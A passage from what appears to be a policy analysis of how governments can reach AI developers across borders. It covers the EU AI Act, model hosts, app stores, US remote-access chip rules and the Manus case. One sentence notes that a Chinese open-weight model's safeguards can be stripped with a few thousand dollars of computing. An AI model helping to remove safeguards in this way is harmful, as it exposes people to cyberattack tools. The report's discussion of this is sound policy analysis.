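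*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes a transparency score based on 21 of the EU AI Act's documentation criteria. It covers 39 models from 13 developers, and they scored 64% on average. Apertus, a Swiss model, scored highest. Its developers designed it with the Act in mind, although Switzerland is outside the EU. A model from Nous Research, a small American developer, scored lowest, at 43%. These scores measure how much a developer has documented. A small open-source developer can score poorly and still have met its legal duties, because the open-source exemption removes most of them.

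In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) studied small publishers on a far larger scale, searching more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models and data. They did this about a month after fines became possible. Only 1,394 pages, or 0.033%, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. Most of these mentions were a sentence or two claiming compliance or passing responsibility to the user.

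That tiny share does not show how many developers are breaking the law, because many of the pages describe datasets, demonstrations or lightly modified models that carry no duties as general-purpose models, and a developer can comply without naming the Act. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many publishers wrongly assume the open-source exemption covers them. They cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence, and a developer cannot claim the exemption without a suitable licence.

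Other users are not making up for the lack of enforcement by regulators. The study found 15 discussions in which someone alleged a breach of the Act. One person started ten of them, and other users reported that person as spam in three.

### After the files are copied

If the Commission fined Quillback, and Quillback paid and deleted its model from the hosting site, everyone who had downloaded the model would still have it. Something similar happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote the owner as saying it retired them partly to prepare for the AI Act. To limit the use of such a model, a regulator has to turn to companies between the developer and the user.

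Hugging Face hosts about three million public models and has an office in Paris, so European regulators can easily reach it. Under the DSA, a host must deal with notices of illegal content and can become liable for illegal content it knowingly leaves up. It is unsettled whether a model without the required paperwork counts as illegal content. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that users' breaches may expose hosts to legal risk, and recommend that hosts automatically check whether a model needs AI Act documentation and tell the publisher what is missing. If Hugging Face went further and refused to list models that lack a required training-data summary, thousands of developers whom the AI Office could never pursue individually would have a reason to write one.

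A determined publisher has alternatives, however. Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, in China. In 2023 the French company Mistral released its first model through BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to each other without a central host. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked the same way earlier that year, and they kept circulating after Meta had copies taken down from several sites. Removal from the main sites makes a model harder for casual users and small businesses to find, but does little to stop anyone who is looking for it.

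Large models need expensive chips, which most businesses rent from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which have data centres and customers in the EU. These providers also offer ready-to-use versions of popular open models. Amazon and Microsoft both added a DeepSeek model within weeks of its release in January 2025. A regulator could press them to withdraw a model, which would remove the easiest way for a company to use it.

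But a customer can also rent a bare machine and install the model on it. The cloud provider usually does not check what is on the machine and often promises not to. Smaller models do not need a cloud provider because they run on a single gaming chip.

Apple and Google control nearly all app downloads on European phones, and they can remove an app in one country while leaving it available in others. This gives regulators a quick way to act against a chatbot whose developer doesn't respond to them. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content under the DSA, after DeepSeek ignored a request to withdraw the app or stop unlawfully sending users' data to China. The commissioner could not order the app's removal this way, so the two companies had to decide for themselves whether to remove it.

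App stores control apps, not weights. Any developer can build a new app on DeepSeek's published model and give it another name.

Regulators can penalise a local bank or police force for using a foreign model, even when they cannot reach its developer. Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, in 2021 for using Clearview unlawfully. In 2024 the Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations that they could also face heavy fines if they used it. These threats kept Clearview out of the European market, even though Clearview's own fines went unpaid.

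The AI Act also places duties on businesses that use high-risk systems, but national authorities will enforce most of these duties, and many governments are late in setting up those authorities. Only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of their single contact point by March, seven months after the deadline, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

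Governments can use their own purchasing in the same way. On 20 November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They examined why Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, adopted these models, and found that American companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems. The committees recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

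A rule of this kind doesn't require jurisdiction over the developer or a way to collect fines in Hangzhou, because it applies to suppliers, who would have to stop using the model to get federal contracts. The committees' main precedent is the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Another House committee warned about its network equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

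Models may be harder to remove than radio equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A buyer may not know which model its supplier is using. The committees are also mostly concerned about dependence on China, so an equally undocumented model from Quillback would probably pass. Germany's *MÖVE* scores are closer to a safety rule, because a ministry could use them to prefer well-documented models from any country.

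Purchasing rules also have no effect on people who don't care about contracts. The report cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The US government put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, but this restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu and does not stop them from downloading what it publishes.

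Card networks and payment processors can cut off a company's income without going to court. In 2025 they put pressure on Civitai, an American site where people share image-generating models. Civitai tightened its rules on explicit content in the spring, but its card processor still dropped it in May. That month Civitai also banned models made to imitate real people. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media.

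The processor was applying its own policy, not a regulator's order, and the AI Act gives the Commission no power to command payment firms. A government can go further and forbid its citizens to deal with a piece of software, as the US Treasury did in 2022 with Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. If card companies dropped Quillback, its paid service would lose most of its European customers within days. The free download would be unaffected because it involves no payments.

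## Whether rules on chips and data centres reach developers who rent abroad

Developers can give a model away without a bank or an app store, but they need chips to train it. Some governments have therefore tried to control the computing power used to train models, which they can do before a model exists and can be copied.

### Why chips are easier to control than files

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the usual argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so the United States can restrict much of the world's supply with the cooperation of a few firms and their governments. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines that TSMC uses.

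Chips also have to be housed somewhere, and a frontier company's largest data centres draw as much power as a city, so nobody can hide them for long. Many developers rent their chips, and the owners record who used how many and for how long, at least for billing.

A small developer is harder to spot. The 2,048 chips that Arcee used would fit in 256 servers, an ordinary rental in a large data centre. But the chips came from the same few makers, and whoever rented them out still had a contract naming the customer.

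### How renting separated chips from their users

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the headquarters test has covered sales of the chips themselves since November 2023, so a Chinese lab could not simply buy them through a Malaysian subsidiary.

A Malaysian company could lawfully buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to a lab in Beijing. The law firm Wiley explains why in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. The chips stay where they are while the customer sends in data and gets results back.

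Chinese companies noticed early. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from a Washington think tank, the speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. Later reports describe training in South-East Asia:

- The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese developer had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. They were taking training data to a Malaysian data centre where their employer had rented about 300 servers. At the usual eight chips each, that is 2,400 chips.
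- In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained the use of about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. A local telecoms company owned them.
- The Financial Times reported that month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres.

These companies went abroad for chips, and there is no sign that they did so to avoid a safety rule. China's rules still apply to whatever they offer the public there. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, count more than 700 models that had completed China's compulsory filing by the end of 2025. Still, the cases show how easily a developer can train in one country while based in another, and a company trying to escape safety duties could do the same.

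### The rule of November 2026

The US government closed part of this route on 19 November 2026 with a rule whose stated aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule has two main licence requirements.

| Situation | Who needs a licence | Main exemption |
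|---|---|---|
| A data centre, in any country, supplies more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP to companies from the listed countries | Whoever supplies the advanced chips, if they know of this use; the data centre's owner or operator, if the use begins later | Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers or social media users |
| Advanced chips go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The exporter | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, subject to regular reports |

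Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

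The connecting factor in the first row is the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent. If the rule had named Malaysia alone, Chinese labs could have moved their rentals to another country within weeks. Changing headquarters is much harder, because the founders must move the people who run the company, and a Chinese parent would have to sell control. Manus showed that it is still possible for a small company, and a start-up with 30 staff has less to move than Alibaba.

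The list of countries can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. It consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The State Department took Cambodia off its embargo list in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then removed it from its own list.

The rule makes assertions about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of these assertions significant but contestable, and expects disputes. The agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

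### What 12 million TPP can train

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) implies the same figure, since it equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they would perform

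760 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Newer chips would not change this much, because the threshold is set in total processing performance (TPP). A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of around 40,000, so about 300 of them reach the limit. The number format matters more, because a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones for the same TPP. DeepSeek trained much of its V3 model in 8 bits.

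On paper, 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP is more than Arcee needed for Trinity Large (about 1.3 × 10^24) and about two-thirds of what DeepSeek needed for V3. Real training runs are less efficient. V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, and 760 chips supply only 1.6 million in 90 days, so training it on 760 chips would have taken about five months. Arcee said it trained Trinity Large in 33 days, but its 2,048 newer chips had at least six times the computing power of a cluster at the threshold. The same run on a threshold cluster would have taken more than six months.

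Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, is a better guide to what the cluster could do in 90 days. Meta trained it from scratch in 1.3 million chip-hours. The cluster could also retrain a much larger open-weight model many times over, since retraining one to make s1 took only seven chip-hours. It could not produce a frontier model, because even running without a break it would need more than a year to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about ten years to reach the American one.

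An earlier American framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 but the government never enforced, treated purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer as low risk, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). That is more than twice the new threshold, though it applied to chips that a company bought and could keep.

### What the rule leaves open

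The rule most affects Chinese companies that rent far more than 760 chips, because those rentals now depend on the Bureau's licensing decisions. Small developers have more ways to avoid it, the simplest being to stay below the threshold. Quillback's model took about 10^24 FLOP, which 760 H100s could supply in around 40 days at 40% utilisation. If Quillback had a Chinese parent, its suppliers might still not need a licence under the remote-access rule, though they would probably need one to bring the chips into Malaysia.

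Much depends on whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule refers to computing for "an entity" from a listed country, while Morrison Foerster describes the total for "companies". If the limit is per customer, one data centre could serve ten small Chinese labs with 700 chips each. If it is combined, a small lab could lose its chips because of who else rents in the same building.

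Some companies may hide their ownership. In the Malaysian case, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese developer first rented through a Singapore subsidiary. When that drew questions, it set up a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent. The November rule covers indirect access and requires data centres to look for Chinese ownership or control, so a shell company does not make the rental lawful. The rental may still go undetected if the data centre does not look closely. American export law treats a supplier who deliberately ignores warning signs as knowing the truth, but investigators have to prove that the supplier did so, and the supplier may be in a country that is slow to help them.

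An honest data centre operator can also find ownership hard to judge. Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* pointed out in 2024 that the government had not explained how to determine where a company is headquartered. This is still a problem for a company like Quillback.

Older chips are a poorer substitute. Nvidia's V100, its leading chip in 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 and appears to fall below the controls. A developer would need 6,000 of them to match 760 H100s, and the chips alone would use more than three times as much electricity. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes large numbers of weaker chips as inefficient but effective, and says the United States underestimated this in its first controls in 2022. A company with state backing can afford the extra chips and electricity more easily than a start-up.

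Developers who use Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's may still be subject to American law. In 2025 the US government warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking its export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. Washington has little means of enforcing that warning inside China. Beijing is pushing Chinese developers towards domestic chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that it discouraged labs from buying Nvidia's H200 even after Washington allowed some sales, although the H200 outperforms the Chinese alternatives. A small developer outside China could rent Huawei chips from a Chinese cloud provider, but would have to adapt its software and accept slower hardware.

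The last option is to spread training over many small sites. Chips in a training run normally exchange results after every step over very fast cables, so developers want them in one building. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends a compressed summary of its changes over the internet, and the sites combine these changes.

In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B described it as the largest run of this kind. Independent participants around the world trained the model, which has 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Six times parameters times tokens gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over a third of what Arcee used for Trinity Large. The method therefore works at a scale that matters for small developers, though that scale is still far from the frontier.

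The rule partly addresses this. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system, including over digital links. The limit would clearly apply to a company that splits its own cluster between two buildings. It is less clear whether the term covers 20 unrelated owners who each contribute a few servers and know only about their own part of the run.

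### Access to finished models

A company that cannot rent enough chips may be able to buy access to a model someone else has trained. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google were supplying advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both American companies confirmed this. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

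The sales were legal. The list mainly restricts business with the Pentagon and does not forbid ordinary commerce. Export law did not prohibit the sales either. As Wiley explains, the government has long held that letting a foreign customer use software on a server is not an export if the customer cannot download it. The November rule covers chips in data centres but leaves most of that position unchanged. A Chinese company's Singapore office can therefore face a headquarters test when it rents a large cluster, but not when it pays for answers from a model running on a similar cluster.

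Suppliers can apply an ownership test themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China, from its services, wherever those companies operate. This also matters for small developers who use distillation, because they need access to a stronger model's answers.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Supporters of tighter rules want cloud providers to check who their customers are, much as banks do. Renting has become the easiest way round the chip controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, and closing that route would require more customer checks. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026), a lawyer's guide to the bill, providers would have to investigate foreign customers more closely, verify their identity and keep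 records of individual transactions.

Rhodium Group's *Shut Out* describes an earlier American effort to make cloud providers monitor and restrict access to powerful computing, partly to stop Chinese companies from training large models. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, Chinese buyers of H200-class chips have to screen for unauthorised remote users. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed that month, would go further by giving the Commerce Department direct authority over foreigners' use of controlled technology through the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The November rule works more indirectly, by requiring a licence for the chips.

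Customer checks could close several of the gaps if providers also reported large rentals to a common authority. Ownership checks would expose many shell companies, and the combined reports would reveal a customer who rents 500 chips from each of four providers, which no single provider can see. Checks would also add little to the cost of a large rental. At $2 per chip-hour, 760 chips for 90 days cost about $3.3 million, enough to justify a careful background check. The same check would not be justified for the $14 rental that was enough to train s1, so checks would do little about developers who modify existing models.

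The first objection is cost. A large provider already has compliance staff, but a small data centre in Johor may not, and it would have to trace foreign owners through unfamiliar registries. Setting the reporting threshold too low would push business towards the biggest providers.

Privacy is a separate problem. Collecting a customer's name and billing records is not very intrusive, but a provider cannot tell from them whether the customer is training a model or running one, let alone whether the model is dangerous. To find out, the provider would have to inspect work that it often promises to keep private, and many customers, including hospitals and banks, have good reasons to insist on that promise.

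Providers also fear losing customers. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns in *AI Export Controls* that limits on remote access would probably slow AI development in the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip restrictions narrowed China's gap with the United States. They cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But Chinese companies could lawfully rent American chips abroad throughout that period, so the figures cannot show how well the controls would have worked without that option.

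Some providers know little about their users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. A day later the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as available without borders. Checking customers who rent computing would be easier, because there are far fewer of them and each signs a contract, but some could switch to a supplier with looser checks.

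Even a provider with perfect records would be enforcing only the rule a government had written. The November rule concerns Chinese access to chips, and an American or European developer can rent in Malaysia without showing that it has tested its model. A government could make safety testing a condition of renting a large cluster, but developers could rent elsewhere unless other countries with large data centres agreed to do the same.

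## Whether home governments can stop developers leaving

When a developer can move its computing between countries, its home government usually has the most power over it. Woodruff argues that the United States would use that power to keep a frontier company at home, but no American frontier company has tried to leave. The Chinese government let a start-up called Manus leave China, then undid the sale that followed.

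### Manus goes to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that breaks a task such as market research into steps and carries them out with other software. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, built it in China and launched it in March 2025. Demand was so high that people resold invitation codes for as much as 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, according to *Manus 16个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅.

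That spring Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in the company. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated its parent in Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), this let it avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. So Manus probably did practise jurisdictional arbitrage, but it avoided an American investment rule, and neither account suggests that it was trying to escape a safety duty.

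By December the company's sales were running at more than $100 million a year. At the end of that month Meta announced that it would buy the company for about $2 billion, four times its valuation in an earlier funding round. The two sides went from first contact to a signed contract in about ten days.

Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation less than two weeks after the purchase of Manus was announced (Rong, 2026). The Financial Times reported that Beijing had also barred the company's Singapore-based founders from leaving China. On 27 April 2026, the office in China's National Development and Reform Commission that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. According to 快科技's *Manus：将恢复以独立公司的形式运营* (2026), officials had concluded that no conditions on the deal could remove the risk. It was the first foreign takeover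 of an AI company that Beijing had publicly blocked under its 2021 review rules.

Meta complied, cutting Manus staff off from its internal data systems in June, and in August Manus announced that it would operate independently again. The separation meant deleting some user data going back to late December, according to AFP's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (2026). On 8 October Manus's parent company announced raising more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and the Chinese technology company Tencent, an existing investor, took part. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a stock listing in Hong Kong.

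Beijing could not reverse all the effects of the sale, because the early investors had already paid out their gains and Meta had spent months learning how the agent performed inside its products.

### What gave Beijing its hold

The wording of the April decision quoted in *消息称 Meta 已完成与 Manus 运营分离* (杨, 2026) gives no detailed reasons. The state broadcaster CCTV explained that the government had banned "bathing-style" relocation, in which a company develops its technology in China, then sheds its Chinese origin abroad before selling itself.

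The fullest explanation of what tied Manus to Chinese jurisdiction comes from a commentary in 虎嗅, which is an outsider's interpretation. It argues that the parties should have asked for a review because Manus had done its core research in China, that Manus's main technology fell under Chinese export controls, and that sending its training data abroad may have broken Chinese data law. On this interpretation, the place of research counts for more than the place of registration. A company can change its registration in a few weeks but can't change where it did its early work. American chip controls rely on a similar idea.

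Beijing also had practical ways to make the parties obey. The founders were in China when it restricted their travel, and investors such as Tencent do most of their business there. Meta had reason to avoid a dispute because it earned about $18 billion in revenue from China in 2024, mostly from companies advertising to customers abroad, according to its annual report. European regulators had no comparable leverage over Clearview AI, whose managers and money were in the United States.

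Singapore did not object when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. On 6 July its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China had broken no Singaporean law. According to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Chee also said that the home country's government, not Singapore, decides whether a technology company may leave, and that Singapore would respect the security concerns of both China and the United States. Companies that move to Singapore should therefore not expect it to defend them against their home governments.

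### China's rules on investment abroad

Premier Li Qiang signed new rules on outbound investment on 5 May, eight days after the Manus decision, and they took effect on 1 July. Officials justified them by citing rising geopolitical risk and the weakness of the older departmental rules, according to 新华社's *司法部、国家发展改革委、商务部负责人就《国务院关于对外投资的规定》答记者问* (2026). The government must have begun drafting the rules well before April, so the Manus case can't be the only cause, but several provisions would have applied to a company in Manus's position.

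Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out China's main rules on outbound investment. They cover individuals living in China as well as companies, though the government has yet to write the detailed procedures for individuals. Investors may not send prohibited technology abroad, and need permission to send restricted technology. These limits also apply to sharing know-how by posting engineers overseas, training foreign staff or giving technical advice. Security reviews can now cover a later sale of an overseas business as well as the original investment, so a founder who leaves lawfully may still need Beijing's approval to sell.

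*从资本出境到能力出境* (虎嗅, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes the change as a shift from watching capital leave to watching capability leave. It suggests asking whether a foreign company ends up able to run, copy and improve something that depended on Chinese data, algorithms and staff. That can happen without anyone transferring a file or a patent. "Capability leaving" has no legal status as a term, but the test suits small AI companies because much of what they own is their engineers' knowledge.

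The fines are less well suited to small developers. An investor who makes a prohibited investment and refuses to undo it can be fined between 0.5% and 1% of the sum invested. For a $2 billion investment, that is $10 million to $20 million. If ten engineers put a total of $200,000 into a Singapore company, it is $1,000 to $2,000. The managers responsible can each be fined a further 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $7,000 to $15,000. The government can also order a sale, confiscate unlawful gains and, where an investor has harmed national security, ban that investor from investing abroad for up to three years. A company hoping for a large sale would have much more to fear from these powers than a group that gives its model away.

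### The October proposal

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, and invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). Rong describes the draft's technical thresholds.

| Technology | Proposed control | Could a small developer meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited | Yes, whatever the model's size |
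| Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service | Restricted | Yes, whatever the model's size |
| Core technology of large models: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Restricted | Very unlikely |
| Agent technology, for example choosing correctly among 200 or more outside tools at least 90% of the time | Restricted | Possibly |
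| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | Possibly |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted | Possibly |

A large model needs to meet only one of the three tests in its row. The first is 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold that the American state laws use. Rong lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as having more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Arcee's largest model is far below the first two thresholds.

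The agent test is the most likely to affect a small company, because it depends on what the software can do. Much of an agent's ability comes from its underlying model, which a ten-person team can download. The American state laws have no test of this kind.

The proposal would leave most AI business unrestricted. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API, website, app or subscription service, and companies could still put lightweight versions on users' own devices. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would therefore need a licence. In July the authorities had discussed stricter controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that would limit foreign access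 to the most advanced models, according to the Reuters report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026).

The proposal does not cover published technology. A company that wants to release a restricted model's weights for the first time would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would in effect let the company leave as soon as it has filed.

A temporary registration duty began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they sell covered technology abroad or license it to foreign users. They must also register if a foreign party takes over the technology's owner or gains control of it, as Meta did with Manus. Exporters decide for themselves whether the duty applies. On the form, they mainly list the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price.

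Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The report comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV. The account was arguing that China had not closed its door, so it had a reason to publicise quick approvals. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models. Both companies are also large enough to have staff for such filings. Their experience is weak evidence of what a small developer would face, or whether it would know it had to register.

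The ministry gave safety as one of its two main reasons for the proposal. It fears that criminals or hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code by itself to attack critical infrastructure, and it wants AI to remain under human control. The ban on exporting such code generators fits that aim, but the rest of the proposal fits it less well. A safety regulator would worry most about open releases, yet the ministry offers an automatic licence for them. A company may need a full licence to sell an untested model's weights to one foreign buyer, but it only needs to file to give the same weights to everyone. That makes sense if the government's main concern is that a foreign rival might gain exclusive control of Chinese technology.

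### The American order to Anthropic

A government has a lot of power over a company that stays, as the US Commerce Department showed in June 2026. On 12 June it used export controls to issue an order on foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for everyone. The department lifted the order, and the models returned on 1 July after 19 days. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心 in Shenzhen, noted the reversal.

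*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice, despite its official policy. A June executive order had asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

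The speed supports part of Woodruff's argument, which relies on the president's ability to use export law quickly and without Congress. The European AI Office, by contrast, spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. The order departed from the government's usual view that access to software on a server is not an export.

But the order only restricted who could use Anthropic's models. It did not require the company to test or repair them, or to publish anything about them. A government could use the same power to enforce a safety duty, for example by blocking foreign sales until a developer had passed an evaluation, though this would have little effect on a company with few foreign customers.

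The order may also give founders a reason to leave. American companies now have to consider that their government could take their best product off the market overnight, though that risk is small for a company like Quillback.

### Whether a state would notice ten people

Beijing did not stop Manus from leaving. The company closed its Chinese offices and moved its core staff in mid-2025, when it was already famous, and there is no public record of an official objection. Beijing began investigating about six months later, after an American company had agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion, so the price and the buyer likely prompted the investigation. A ten-person team that moves abroad without a large sale would have neither a high price nor a foreign buyer to alert the government.

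The July rules would in principle apply much earlier, because they cover individuals and the movement of staff. 安永's *中国对外投资监管整合升级* (2026), an analysis by the accounting firm EY, warns that people who personally transfer restricted technology abroad may now face direct legal liability. Enforcement still depends on someone telling the government. An investor, bank or buyer will often do so when a large company moves, but there may be no transaction to report when ten engineers resign and fly to Singapore over several months.

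Chinese officials do pay attention to small companies that look promising. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that officials had told such AI firms to refuse American capital in future funding rounds unless they had government approval. This probably affects start-ups raising money from well-known funds, but is less likely to affect a group of volunteers, or a company that adapts other people's models and has no outside investors.

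The October proposal also appears to leave a simple loophole. A team could publish its restricted technology under the automatic licence, after which the catalogue would no longer cover it. The team could then move to Singapore and build its business on the public release. It would still have to leave unpublished work behind, so a company whose value lies in its secrets would gain little. A publisher of open weights, however, plans to release its technology anyway. The ministry could close the loophole in the final text.

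Governments may also not mind losing a small developer. Beijing acted because it did not want an American rival to own a valuable Chinese product. A government has less reason to stop a careless developer of little commercial value, whose departure moves the problem out of its territory without making harm any less likely. A home state that cares only about its own advantage will therefore keep the companies it values and let the others go, whether or not they are safe.

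Keeping developers at home does not necessarily keep them under a state's safety rules. China's compulsory filing covers only services offered to the public in China, so a Chinese company that sells only to customers abroad can avoid it without leaving Hangzhou. The protections those customers get then depend on their own countries' rules.

Founders can avoid their home state's control most easily when they start the company. Manus was vulnerable because it had done its research in China before it moved. According to the commentary in 虎嗅, Chinese founders can no longer build at home, put a foreign company on top and sell to a foreign buyer. They could instead raise Chinese money and list on a stock exchange, as Manus may do, or emigrate before they start and then hire and raise money abroad. The July rules apply to investors in China, so they seem not to cover founders who emigrate first,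 though Beijing could still put pressure on those who return to visit family.

There is little evidence yet that founders are choosing to start abroad for this reason. Lim and Loo conducted interviews just before the July rules took effect. Ellen Cheng, a Chinese entrepreneur in Singapore who works with AI founders, said most of them were unfazed. She said they still considered Singapore the best base for reaching the world market and knew that Chinese law on talent and data exports would apply to them even there. Celia Yin, who advises Chinese companies on moving abroad, said firms usually study a foreign market for at least a year and would not base the decision on one policy document. But Liu Tingting, a lawyer, expected investment in sensitive sectors to slow because companies could not tell where Beijing would draw the line.

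## What finance shows about rules that stop at the border

Nussbaum had finance in mind when he predicted that AI would go offshore. Governments have been trying to close the gaps in financial regulation since the 1970s, with mixed results. Bank supervisors learned not to rely on where a bank is registered after a large one avoided effective supervision for almost 20 years. Similarly, Beijing treated Manus as Chinese because its engineers had done their research in China, even though its parent company was in Singapore.

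### BCCI and the supervision of whole groups

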